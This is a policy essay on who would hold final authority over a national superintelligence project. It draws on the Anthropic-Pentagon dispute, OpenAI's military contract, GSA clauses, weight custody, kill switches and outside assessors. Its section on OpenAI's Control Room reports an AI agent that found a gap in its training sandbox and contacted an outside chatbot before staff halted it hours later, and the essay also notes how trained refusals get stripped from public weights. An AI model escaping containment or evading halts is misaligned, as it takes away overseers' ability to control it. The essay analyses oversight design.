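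The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an alternative reading they could adopt.

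### Refusing a supplier and compelling one

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. Lin, who ruled against the government on almost everything else, said this freedom was undisputed. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products.

However, the government could not stop using Claude quickly. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. He never had to act on the threat, because Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition. By the earlier test for final authority, the Pentagon could enforce its decision, but only over a period of months.

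The dispute left open whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to force a lab to remove its usage limits or retrain its model. Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the act in favor of the designation.

The designation might pressure a lab into accepting terms that no court had ordered. Henderson said future contractors would have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a label as a national security threat. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. It still kept both limits. By the time of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion, so it could afford to refuse. A lab that earned most of its money from the government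 would find it much harder to refuse.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defends this kind of pressure. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. He has a point about systems that must not fail. But his argument supports refusing to buy from such a vendor, which Anthropic never contested, rather than punishing the vendor for publicly explaining its position.

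The government soon wanted Anthropic's next model despite the designation. In April, about a month later, the company briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model and talked with the White House about working together. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy it. Lin thought these talks were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. They also show that having a copy of Claude did little to keep the Pentagon from depending on Anthropic. The Pentagon could run that copy without the company's permission, but only Anthropic could provide Mythos.

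Hegseth's strongest bargaining advantage was that the Pentagon had other vendors. A national project that merged the leading labs would remove that option. The government could still refuse to use what the merged lab built, but it would then have to do without the most capable system or find a way to make people build it differently.

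## What would a contract have to say?

With only one merged lab to buy from, the government would depend heavily on its contract with that lab. The contract could not list every use of a superintelligence, but it could specify who holds copies of the system, who may change it and who keeps it running during a dispute. The closest real examples, both from 2026, are OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon and a standard clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government.

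### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI already had a Pentagon contract from June 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes. A public contract record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, lists it as an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that most procurement rules don't cover, with June 2027 as its latest end date. On February 27, 2026, the day the government banned Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to extend the work to classified networks.

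OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract's wording, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused this kind of clause. OpenAI also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI kept most of the operational control. It runs the models in the cloud, so the Pentagon gets no copy to install on a drone. It has "full discretion" over its safety stack, including the classifiers that screen prompts, which it can update. Its cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the users, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon violates the terms. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, has said that the company controls which models it deploys. According to Fortune's *OpenAI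 CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), the company may also train the models to resist instructions that cross its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

So the Pentagon got a broader promise from OpenAI than from Anthropic, but probably less power to enforce it. Anthropic had delivered a copy of Claude that it could not switch off. OpenAI could block a lawful request by changing a classifier, and the Pentagon could not get the use it was entitled to without the company's cooperation. Amazon is also involved. CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI would supply its classified work through Amazon's cloud business.

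This reading could be wrong, because most of the agreement is secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the outlet had to sue to obtain. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment, and that section might give the Pentagon powers that OpenAI didn't mention. Congress has had little more information. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks but disclosed only that the agreements allow "lawful operational use".

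### Permitted uses

The meaning of an any-lawful-use clause changes whenever the law does. OpenAI says its contract locks in the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, and Mulligan said "applicable law" was meant that way, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo*. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI's view appears to be wrong, based on 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. The published wording supports their conclusion because it gives a date for only one rule, a 2023 directive about testing autonomous systems.

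The weapons limit has a more basic weakness. The system may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that only department policy seems to regulate autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by rewriting its own directive. In July, OpenAI said its contracts allow "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is stricter than its published wording.

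A March 2 amendment to the surveillance terms bars intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data that the government buys from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the amendment was an improvement if both sides act in good faith. But in comments reproduced in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Zvi, 2026), he also explained how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer could get around it. Surveillance law defines "surveillance" narrowly, as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records doesn't count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest persistence, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque might not count either.

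Permitting a use in a contract also doesn't ensure that the model will comply. When OpenAI joined an earlier Pentagon platform, it accepted all lawful uses but supplied the same ChatGPT it gives the public, with its usual guardrails, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Google and xAI removed some of their guardrails. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its clause, tried to prevent this problem by prohibiting refusals based on a vendor's "discretionary policies". But the draft explicitly did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they would have to turn off their filters but could leave the trained refusals in place.

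The Pentagon may also have wanted models that rarely refuse requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in one of the contract documents. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

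A contract for a superintelligence would also have to settle who decides whether a disputed use is lawful, and what happens until they decide. A lawful-use clause does little to stop a dishonest government if the government's own lawyers make that decision, but letting the lab make it gives the lab a veto over national policy.

### The weights and the right to change them

To run the system without the lab, the government needs the weights and the legal right to copy and modify them. Under the Pentagon's standard rules for software, the government's rights depend mostly on who paid to develop it.

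| Who paid | Category | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited rights | Use, change, copy and share the software for any purpose |
| Both | Government purpose rights | The same for government work, including giving it to a rival contractor, but not for commercial use; these rights usually become unlimited after five years |
| The contractor | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups, modify it and share it with very few outsiders |
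| The contractor, for a product it sells to the public | The vendor's commercial license | Whatever the license allows |

Today's frontier models belong in the last row. A project that paid to train a new model from scratch would have a good claim to unlimited rights over it, though the lab would bring code and methods it had developed with its own money. The rules were also written for ordinary programs, so lawyers could argue over whether weights count as software or data. An other transaction agreement avoids these categories and lets the two sides negotiate every right, which helps whichever side has more bargaining power.

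A right to use a model would not by itself oblige the lab to hand it over, so the contract would have to list what the lab must deliver and when. Besides the weights, the government would need the software that runs them, the filters, the safety tests and, if it ever wanted to retrain the model, the training code and data. The lab could deposit all this with a neutral third party, which would release it if the lab broke the contract. Software buyers often use this arrangement, called escrow. It fails if the deposit is out of date or the parties disagree about whether the lab has broken the contract, and the deposit would be an obvious target for spies.

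Under the March GSA draft, the government owns anything the vendor develops specially for it, including customized models, and the vendor keeps the base model. But a customized model is usually the base model with some of its weights changed, so it isn't clear what the government could take away. Developers can also store the changes in a small separate file, which is easy to hand over but useless without the base model.

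### Changes and new versions

The right to approve changes is meant to stop a lab from altering how the system behaves without the government's consent. The GSA draft would only require a vendor to report a change that weakens safeguards or makes the output more biased, within seven days of identifying it. The model might have been answering officials differently for weeks before the government was told.

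Approval is easier to enforce when the government has its own copy of the model. It can compute a short fingerprint of the weights file, which changes if anyone alters even one number, and run only the version it has tested. A customer who uses a model on the lab's servers can't check the file and has to infer changes from the answers. In either case, officials who approve a new model from a description learn little about how it will behave, because retraining often has unintended effects.

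A government could also abuse this right by rejecting every version that refuses to help it monitor critics. The GSA draft has a mild form of the problem, because the government could change its demands after signing. When the government asks, vendors must make commercial efforts to implement, "to the maximum extent possible", directives that the White House budget office issues during the contract.

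Frozen versions soon fall behind, so access to later ones is at least as important. Under the GSA draft, a vendor must make a "reasonable effort" to let the government evaluate a major new version for 30 days before it replaces the old one. The government gets time to prepare for the replacement, but no right to a stronger model that the lab keeps for its own use. In a superintelligence project, that internal model might be the one that matters. The obligation to provide access would therefore have to begin when the lab finishes training a model, even if the lab doesn't plan to sell it. It would also have to cover the lab's sister companies, or the lab could build the next system in one of them. The contract should also set a price or a pricing formula, because otherwise the lab could comply by offering access at a prohibitive price.

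### Keeping the system running

A ban on unilateral suspension requires the lab to keep providing the service during a dispute with the government. The standard disputes clause in ordinary federal contracts similarly requires the contractor to keep working until the dispute is resolved, but other transaction agreements don't automatically include that clause. OpenAI's right to terminate if the Pentagon violates the terms works against such a ban, because the company would initially decide whether a violation had occurred.

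Even a well-written ban on suspending service can miss actions that amount to a suspension. A lab can leave the service on but set its classifiers to reject more requests, give the government less computing power, or withdraw its engineers. The contract would need measurable minimums for speed and capacity and a maximum refusal rate, all tested on lawful tasks that the lab hasn't seen.

The promise also has to come from the lab itself. The government often buys AI through a cloud provider or an integrator such as Palantir, so the lab may not have signed the contract. The March GSA draft would make the main contractor responsible for the lab's compliance. The government could then sue the contractor, but the contractor could not turn the model back on. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the June version would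 pass its requirements down to developers who are not party to the main contract.

The June version is otherwise friendlier to vendors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA dropped its demand for a license covering any lawful government purpose, exempted trade secrets from the documentation vendors must hand over, and required itself to give vendors written notice and a chance to fix their failures before it ends a contract over them. These terms are reasonable for office software, but a notice period could use up all the time available in a superintelligence project.

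The hardest question is whether a lab should ever be allowed to stop the system. Its engineers may be the first to notice a malfunction, and a total ban on stopping would punish them for acting. A sensible exception would let them pause the system for a few hours in a technical emergency and require them to show the evidence to a government team on site. The exception should be narrow, because a lab could call almost any disagreement a safety problem.

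### Audits and access to researchers

An audit clause would let the government check whether the lab is keeping its other promises. The GSA draft lets the government run automated tests on the deployed system at any time, using its own questions, and keep the questions and methods secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. These rights are quite strong, but they cover only the system that officials use. The tests would not reveal a more capable model elsewhere in the company, or an instruction to the training team to make the next version more cautious about military work.

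The Pentagon may not get much more from its own contracts. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the department has the data to monitor how proprietary systems perform. The 2025 agreements that The Intercept obtained do require the four labs to brief officials on their models' performance and likely future abilities, forecast risks and take part in simulated crises. This can be useful, but the labs decide what goes into the briefings. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

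Officials would need the right to read training logs and test results as the lab's staff see them, and to question researchers without a manager in the room. The lab would have to promise not to punish anyone for answering. The arrangement could still fail if the officials didn't know what to ask.

Under OpenAI's agreement, people move mainly in the other direction, from the company into the military. Its engineers may work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region. They can help officials use the system, and they may notice misuse that a contract lawyer in San Francisco would miss. They also learn a great deal about how the military depends on their employer.

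### Taking over operation

Step-in rights let a customer take over a service temporarily when the contractor fails. In August 2018 the British government used such a right to take over Birmingham prison from the security company G4S, and sent in its own governor and extra officers. The government had the building, a public prison service to draw on, and staff who mostly stayed at work.

For an AI system, the clause would have to give government operators the administrator passwords, encryption keys, manuals and any licenses they needed. It would also have to let the government step in before any dispute over its reasons was settled, since a lab could otherwise contest the trigger until the emergency was over. Nobody could rely on the clause without rehearsing it, because a government team that had never run the system would probably discover a missing password only during an emergency.

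A vague trigger such as "national security" would be dangerous because it would let the president take over a lab without asking Congress. Narrow triggers, such as a lab's refusal to carry out a confirmed order, would make this harder, as would a fixed time limit.

Federal contracts often name key staff and forbid the contractor to replace them without permission. These clauses bind the company, but the staff can still quit. Courts almost never order anyone to keep doing a job, and California, where most of the labs are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. The government could pay bonuses that researchers would lose by leaving early, though money would probably not keep someone who wanted to resign over how the system was used. It could also make the lab waive any right to stop researchers from working for the government or a new operator.

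The contract would need terms for handing over the system when it ends. The GSA draft would require vendors to export all government data in common formats, then delete it along with any custom models and certify the deletion. An agency that didn't plan ahead could be left with its data but no working system. A better clause would require the lab to deliver a working copy of the system, train the new operator and stay until that operator passed an agreed test. After the February ban, the Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace Claude, which gives some idea of how long even an ordinary handover might take.

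### An order the lab refuses

Suppose American intelligence learns on Monday morning that an attack on the electricity grid is planned for Wednesday morning. The government orders the lab to use the AI system to disable the attackers' network. Government lawyers consider the order lawful, and the contract allows every lawful use and bars the lab from suspending service. The lab's leaders refuse because they think the damage could spread to civilian hospitals.

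| Arrangement | Who can delay | Who can act | What a court could do in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the lab's own servers | The lab, by blocking or ignoring the request | Only the lab | Perhaps order the lab to comply, but not do the work itself |
| A copy of the weights in a government cloud | The model, if its training makes it refuse; the lab, if the government's operators need help | The government, if it has trained operators | Perhaps stop the government, though judges would be reluctant |
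| A government-owned, contractor-operated site | The operating staff, by refusing together | The government, if it has a replacement crew | Order the company not to obstruct, but not make its employees work |

A lab that controls access to its servers can get its way by doing nothing. The government would have to persuade it, threaten it or get a court order. Judges can act quickly. On June 15, 1971, the Nixon administration asked a federal judge to stop The New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and he issued a temporary order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper 15 days later. But that order only required the newspaper to wait. Courts generally require a stronger case before they order someone to act, and a judge deciding whether to order the lab to act would also have to consider the hospitals.

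Other recent experience is less encouraging. After Anthropic filed its case, the D.C. Circuit took about a month to decide whether to suspend the Pentagon's designation and more than six months to rule on the designation itself. Ordinary contract disputes go first to the contracting officer, then to a specialized board or court that mostly awards money.

A judge's order might still come too late to help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the judge rules in time, a 60% chance that the ruling favors the government, and a 70% chance that the lab then completes the operation before the deadline. The government would get what it ordered only about 25% of the time. Even after losing in court, the lab could miss the deadline deliberately, because no judge can easily tell whether an engineer is working slowly on purpose.

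If the government had a copy of the model in its cloud, the lab would have to go to court quickly to stop officials from using it, and its chances would be poor. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the trade-secrets case, also established that an owner generally can't block a lawfully authorized taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterward. A separate statute similarly limits patent and copyright owners to money when the government uses their work. The main obstacle would be the model itself, if its training made it refuse. Officials could then rephrase the task, try an older version or attempt a quick retraining. Outside researchers have often removed refusals from models whose weights are public, sometimes within hours, but retraining could also change other behavior, and an emergency would leave little time to check.

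At a government-owned site, officials could dismiss a manager who refused an order and ask the deputy to carry it out. This would work well unless the whole shift agreed with the manager. The government could lock the staff out at once, but that would stop the system without carrying out the order. Replacing DuPont at Hanford took the government about a year. Ownership would help within 48 hours only if a second crew already had clearances, passwords and recent practice.

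The three arrangements would work quite differently if the government's lawyers were wrong and the "attackers" were a domestic protest movement that the president wanted to silence. A lab that runs its own servers could refuse and let a judge examine the order before anyone acted on it. If the government had its own copy, it could do the harm within the same 48 hours, and the lab might not find out. A government-owned site falls somewhere between, because its operators would see the order and could refuse as a group.

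### Why damages are a poor substitute for possession

Contract law usually gives the injured side money. If a contractor fails to deliver trucks, for example, the government can buy them elsewhere and charge the contractor the extra cost. This remedy wouldn't work if the contractor had the only superintelligence in the country, because no other domestic supplier could replace it.

Damages would also be hard to set. If a rival country used a two-day delay to gain a lasting military advantage, nobody could prove the size of the loss. If the contract capped the lab's liability at the contract's own value, the lab might choose to pay rather than comply. The 2025 prototype contracts were worth up to $200 million each, about 0.01% of Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. The government couldn't solve this with an enormous fine, because courts usually refuse to enforce a sum that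 looks like a punishment instead of an estimate of the loss.

Litigation also depends on the loser obeying the court's ruling. A company that makes trucks can be expected to obey, but a group that had used a superintelligence to gain control of computer networks, money or weapons during the dispute might not need to, and neither might a president who had used it against Congress. If the system can shift power that fast, a ruling six months later may be unable to reverse the advantage of the party that held it on the first day.

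Damages offer even less protection against misuse by the government. If officials used a lab's system against citizens, the lab could terminate the contract, as OpenAI says it could, but that would not erase any copy the government already held. The lab might recover its lost fees. The citizens, who were not party to the contract, would have to find out about the misuse and bring their own cases.

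## What would the government have to hold and be able to do itself?

To carry out an order without the lab's help, the government would need the model weights, enough computing power to run them, the credentials needed to admit users and approve changes, the training records and code, and people who can run and retrain the model. Today the labs and their cloud providers hold almost all of this. The Pentagon had a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not access after delivering it, but still depended on Anthropic for the next model.

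### What happens if the lab keeps each one

If only the lab holds the weights, the government is just a customer, and the lab can cut off its access. Giving the government an encrypted copy doesn't change this if only the lab can decrypt it.

A government that held the weights but had no computers of its own couldn't run them. It would have to ask the lab or a cloud company for capacity in the middle of a dispute, when their chips would probably be busy with other customers. Holding the data center also gives the government a crude way to stop the system. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, thinks that stopping a single building or data center could be "trivially easy", for instance by cutting the power. Stopping the system is much harder when copies run at many sites.

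Credentials are the passwords and cryptographic keys that computers check before they accept a command. It would probably be safest to require keys from both the government and the lab to change the system, and to let the government stop it with its own key alone. If the lab held all the credentials, the government could own the building, the chips and the weights and still be locked out while the lab's engineers replaced the model overnight. If the government held them all, officials could lock out the engineers who know how to fix a dangerous fault.

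The government would need the lab's code and its training records, which show what data the lab used, what behavior it rewarded and what went wrong. Without these, the government could run the model but would struggle to explain strange behavior or to retrain the model without damaging it. It also couldn't check whether the lab had trained the model as instructed.

If the lab keeps all the skilled people, the government may not be able to use anything else it holds. How many skilled people the government needs depends on the order it gives.

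| Order | Weights | Computers | Credentials | Records and code | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at one site | No | Access to the power supply | No | No | A few technicians |
| Stop one task and leave the rest running | No | Yes | Yes | No | Operators |
| Use the system for something new | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Operators |
| Change how it behaves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Researchers |
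| Train a successor | Helpful | Yes, and far more of them | Yes | Yes | Many researchers |

The government would need fairly few resources to be able to stop the system, but to change or replace the system, it would need something close to a second lab.

Every item the government holds also makes it easier for officials to misuse the system, because they would need cooperation from fewer people outside government. A cautious Congress might therefore give the executive branch what it needs for the first three rows and leave the records, code and researchers elsewhere. That would be a weak safeguard by itself, since people with only the weights have often removed a model's trained refusals.

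### Securing the site

The government would gain little from holding a system that an enemy could disable or copy. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured an AI data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. They concluded that an attacker could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months for $20,000 to $30,000. The outage estimate came from the site's head of security, who guessed "A year? Six months at least."

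These numbers are estimates from one visit, and Harris and Harris blacked out the method, so outsiders can't check the cost. The length of the outage is easier to believe, because many critical components are on back-order for years. Harris and Harris also say simple, inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. A government that relied on one site could still lose the use of its system at the worst moment, so it would need a second site with its own copy of the weights.

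Harris and Harris also worry about dependence on Chinese components. They report that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations, which feed power to data centers, contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. China could also slow down deliveries to American labs and blame high demand. A former intelligence official told them the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the equipment. No project could meet that standard soon, and Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible and that a project must sacrifice some security for speed.

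RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines the five security levels usually used to judge how well weights are protected. Level 3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and insiders. Level 4 should stop "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", meaning the intelligence agencies of the most capable states. Level 5 (SL5) should stop those agencies even when the theft is one of their top priorities. Its requirements include storing the weights on a completely isolated network, inspecting devices rigorously and routinely, disabling most communication in the hardware itself, and formally verifying key components.

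Harris and Harris think a superintelligence would almost certainly need RAND's SL5 security level. They also point out that RAND's levels cover only theft, so a site could meet SL5 and still be easy to disable.

They claim that existing data centers "probably" can't be retrofitted to SL5, and several security experts they interviewed agreed that SL5 would require new buildings. The claim is plausible because some protections depend on a building's layout and on where its parts came from, though a government in a hurry might accept an imperfect retrofit. A new data center can take well over a year to build. A new gas plant to power it takes five to seven years, or just over two if the government removes delays in permits and supplies. Even then, a project that began in January 2027 and needed its own gas plant would not be ready until 2029.

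The labs are probably still well short of SL5. In early 2025, a former cyber operator told Harris and Harris that current clusters were "not even close to being close". Another expert thought that reaching SL4 alone would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. A lab that started when their report came out in April 2025 would reach SL4 in October 2026 at the earliest.

OpenAI has since adopted one measure that resembles part of SL5. It now trains its frontier models on a cluster completely cut off from the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Teams of its strongest models test the barriers by continually trying to break out. OpenAI built this isolation to keep its models from escaping. It would also make some thefts harder, but it doesn't deal with disloyal employees or compromised components. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*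 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes RAND's finding that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights.

SL5 would help the government keep final authority as well as keep out spies. A lab can't remotely switch off or alter a model on an isolated network, so control would depend on who guards the building and who works inside. The isolation would also make it easier for a government to hide misuse, because its guards could turn away a judge's expert or an inspector from Congress.

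### Who may order a halt

In November 2026 OpenAI announced the kind of switch a government would want to hold. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the new system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Before a researcher's job can use a model, Control Room has to give it an ID linked to an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. The computers running the model check with Control Room that the ID is still valid each time the job requests output, so marking the ID as terminated stops the job.

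The switch works even if the job's own code ignores it. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from a cache, which stores recent approvals so that the computers can handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, all model output stops. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems but can't reach a stolen copy of a model. The company has separate ways to take down its public models.

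OpenAI built Control Room after an incident on September 20, 2026, in which an AI agent found a gap in the restrictions on a training sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours after the alert to end it by hand. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

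A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule that should have prevented this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff had to pause a run immediately if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. Control Room removes most of the technical delay, but the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop the job.

At OpenAI, "a person or monitoring system" can order a job stopped, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group may review its safety decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A government official who wanted to stop a job would have to persuade or order the company to do it.

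Several bills would change who decides, and they disagree about who it should be:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
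- The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed shutdown power, but it would suit a superintelligence project poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would not cover a lab's unreleased internal model. It would also exclude incidents during structured testing, even though the July breach of Hugging Face that prompted the bill began in such a test.

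Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too slow for an emergency. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion for a full year. That is about a third of one percent of Anthropic's market value in early December, so a lab determined to keep going could afford it. The threat would work better if the government could also cut off the lab's electricity.

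Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that both technical staff and project leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. This makes sense for training runs, where a false alarm wastes some computing time but a missed warning could be disastrous. But mistakenly stopping a system that defends the electricity grid could let an attack through. The government would need to decide in advance which jobs any engineer may stop and which they may stop only with a senior official's approval.

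Senior officials can only decide quickly if the warning reaches them quickly. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified CIA report which found that, within a year, critical intelligence was reaching the White House in less than an hour, down from nine and a half hours. A project could copy the system, but even an hour would be slow compared with a 35-second switch, so engineers on site would still need the right to act first.

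A government could also misuse the power to halt. A president could shut down a lab's public service during an election campaign, or stop a safety test that was about to embarrass the administration. Control Room's design, which stops one job at a time, suggests a partial safeguard. A law could let officials halt a particular job immediately but require a judge's approval to shut down a whole company.

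### What outsiders can see inside the labs

The government needs someone inside the lab who doesn't rely on the lab's own account, so that it can know when to order a halt and whether the lab obeyed. The people who come closest to filling this role work for private organizations.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

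OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on the situation one former researcher described to Harris and Harris, in which labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. An assessor with broad enough access could tell whether a lab had really ended an internal training run, which outsiders could hardly check before.

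However, the comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. Bank examiners work for public regulators and have legal powers, while the assessors have only the access the labs agreed to. The companies can limit that access and dispense with the evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). During a dispute, when the assessments would matter most, a lab could narrow an assessor's scope to hide something from the government.

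The government may also learn less than the assessors do. Redactions are reasonable in a public report, since details about a lab's security could help spies, but officials deciding whether to stop a training run may need those details. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, suggests that labs file unredacted versions of their transparency reports with a regulator. The same rule could apply to assessors' findings. Assessors would also need the right to call officials immediately, because a delay of a few weeks would make a warning useless.

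Khan also questions whether private assessors should do this work. There are only about five frontier labs, so the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently. To do that, it would need staff who understand what they are assessing.

### Could the government hire the people it needs?

The best test of whether the government can recruit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

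CAISI shows that the government can attract excellent people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

But the center is tiny. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. The British counterpart has about six to eight times as much money, depending on the estimate, and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the center found.

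More money would help, and the amount needed is small for a national project. A bill in the House would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. If each expert cost $500,000 a year, an invented figure that includes support and equipment, $10 million would pay for 20 people and $100 million for 200. $100 million is 5% of the cost of the data center that Harris and Harris describe.

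Pay is a harder problem than the total budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve temporary "tours of duty". Special hiring rules could bring people in faster, but Khan notes that they wouldn't close the pay gap. People on short tours may also have recently worked at the lab they oversee and may hope to return, which gives them a reason not to offend it. Conflict-of-interest rules could reduce this problem but would shrink the pool of candidates.

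Security rules would further shrink the pool of available researchers. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and the government generally gives security clearances only to U.S. citizens.

The administration has also driven away people it had recruited. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the center still had no permanent head. In June the center stopped publishing its model assessments because the administration told it to. It appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June export order, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

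CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* recounts an October news report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The move could give technical experts more influence over the president's decisions, but it could also make it easier for the White House to suppress unwelcome findings, as some critics told the Associated Press they fear. Experts have little reason to take a pay cut to work for the government if they expect politicians to ignore or bury their work.

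Officials who lack technical knowledge can misjudge what is possible. In December 2024 Energy Department officials told Harris and Harris that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within the next couple of years. People installing gas turbines at the time said that three to five gigawatts was possible. Harris and Harris guess that the officials were considering only low-carbon sources. Without a second opinion, the government might have planned a much smaller project than it could build.

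Running a model is harder than testing one, and CAISI doesn't run frontier systems for the rest of the government. The government could probably build a crew of operators in a few years, as the military did for atomic bombs, because operators mainly need training, clearances and regular practice. Researchers who can retrain a frontier model are much scarcer.

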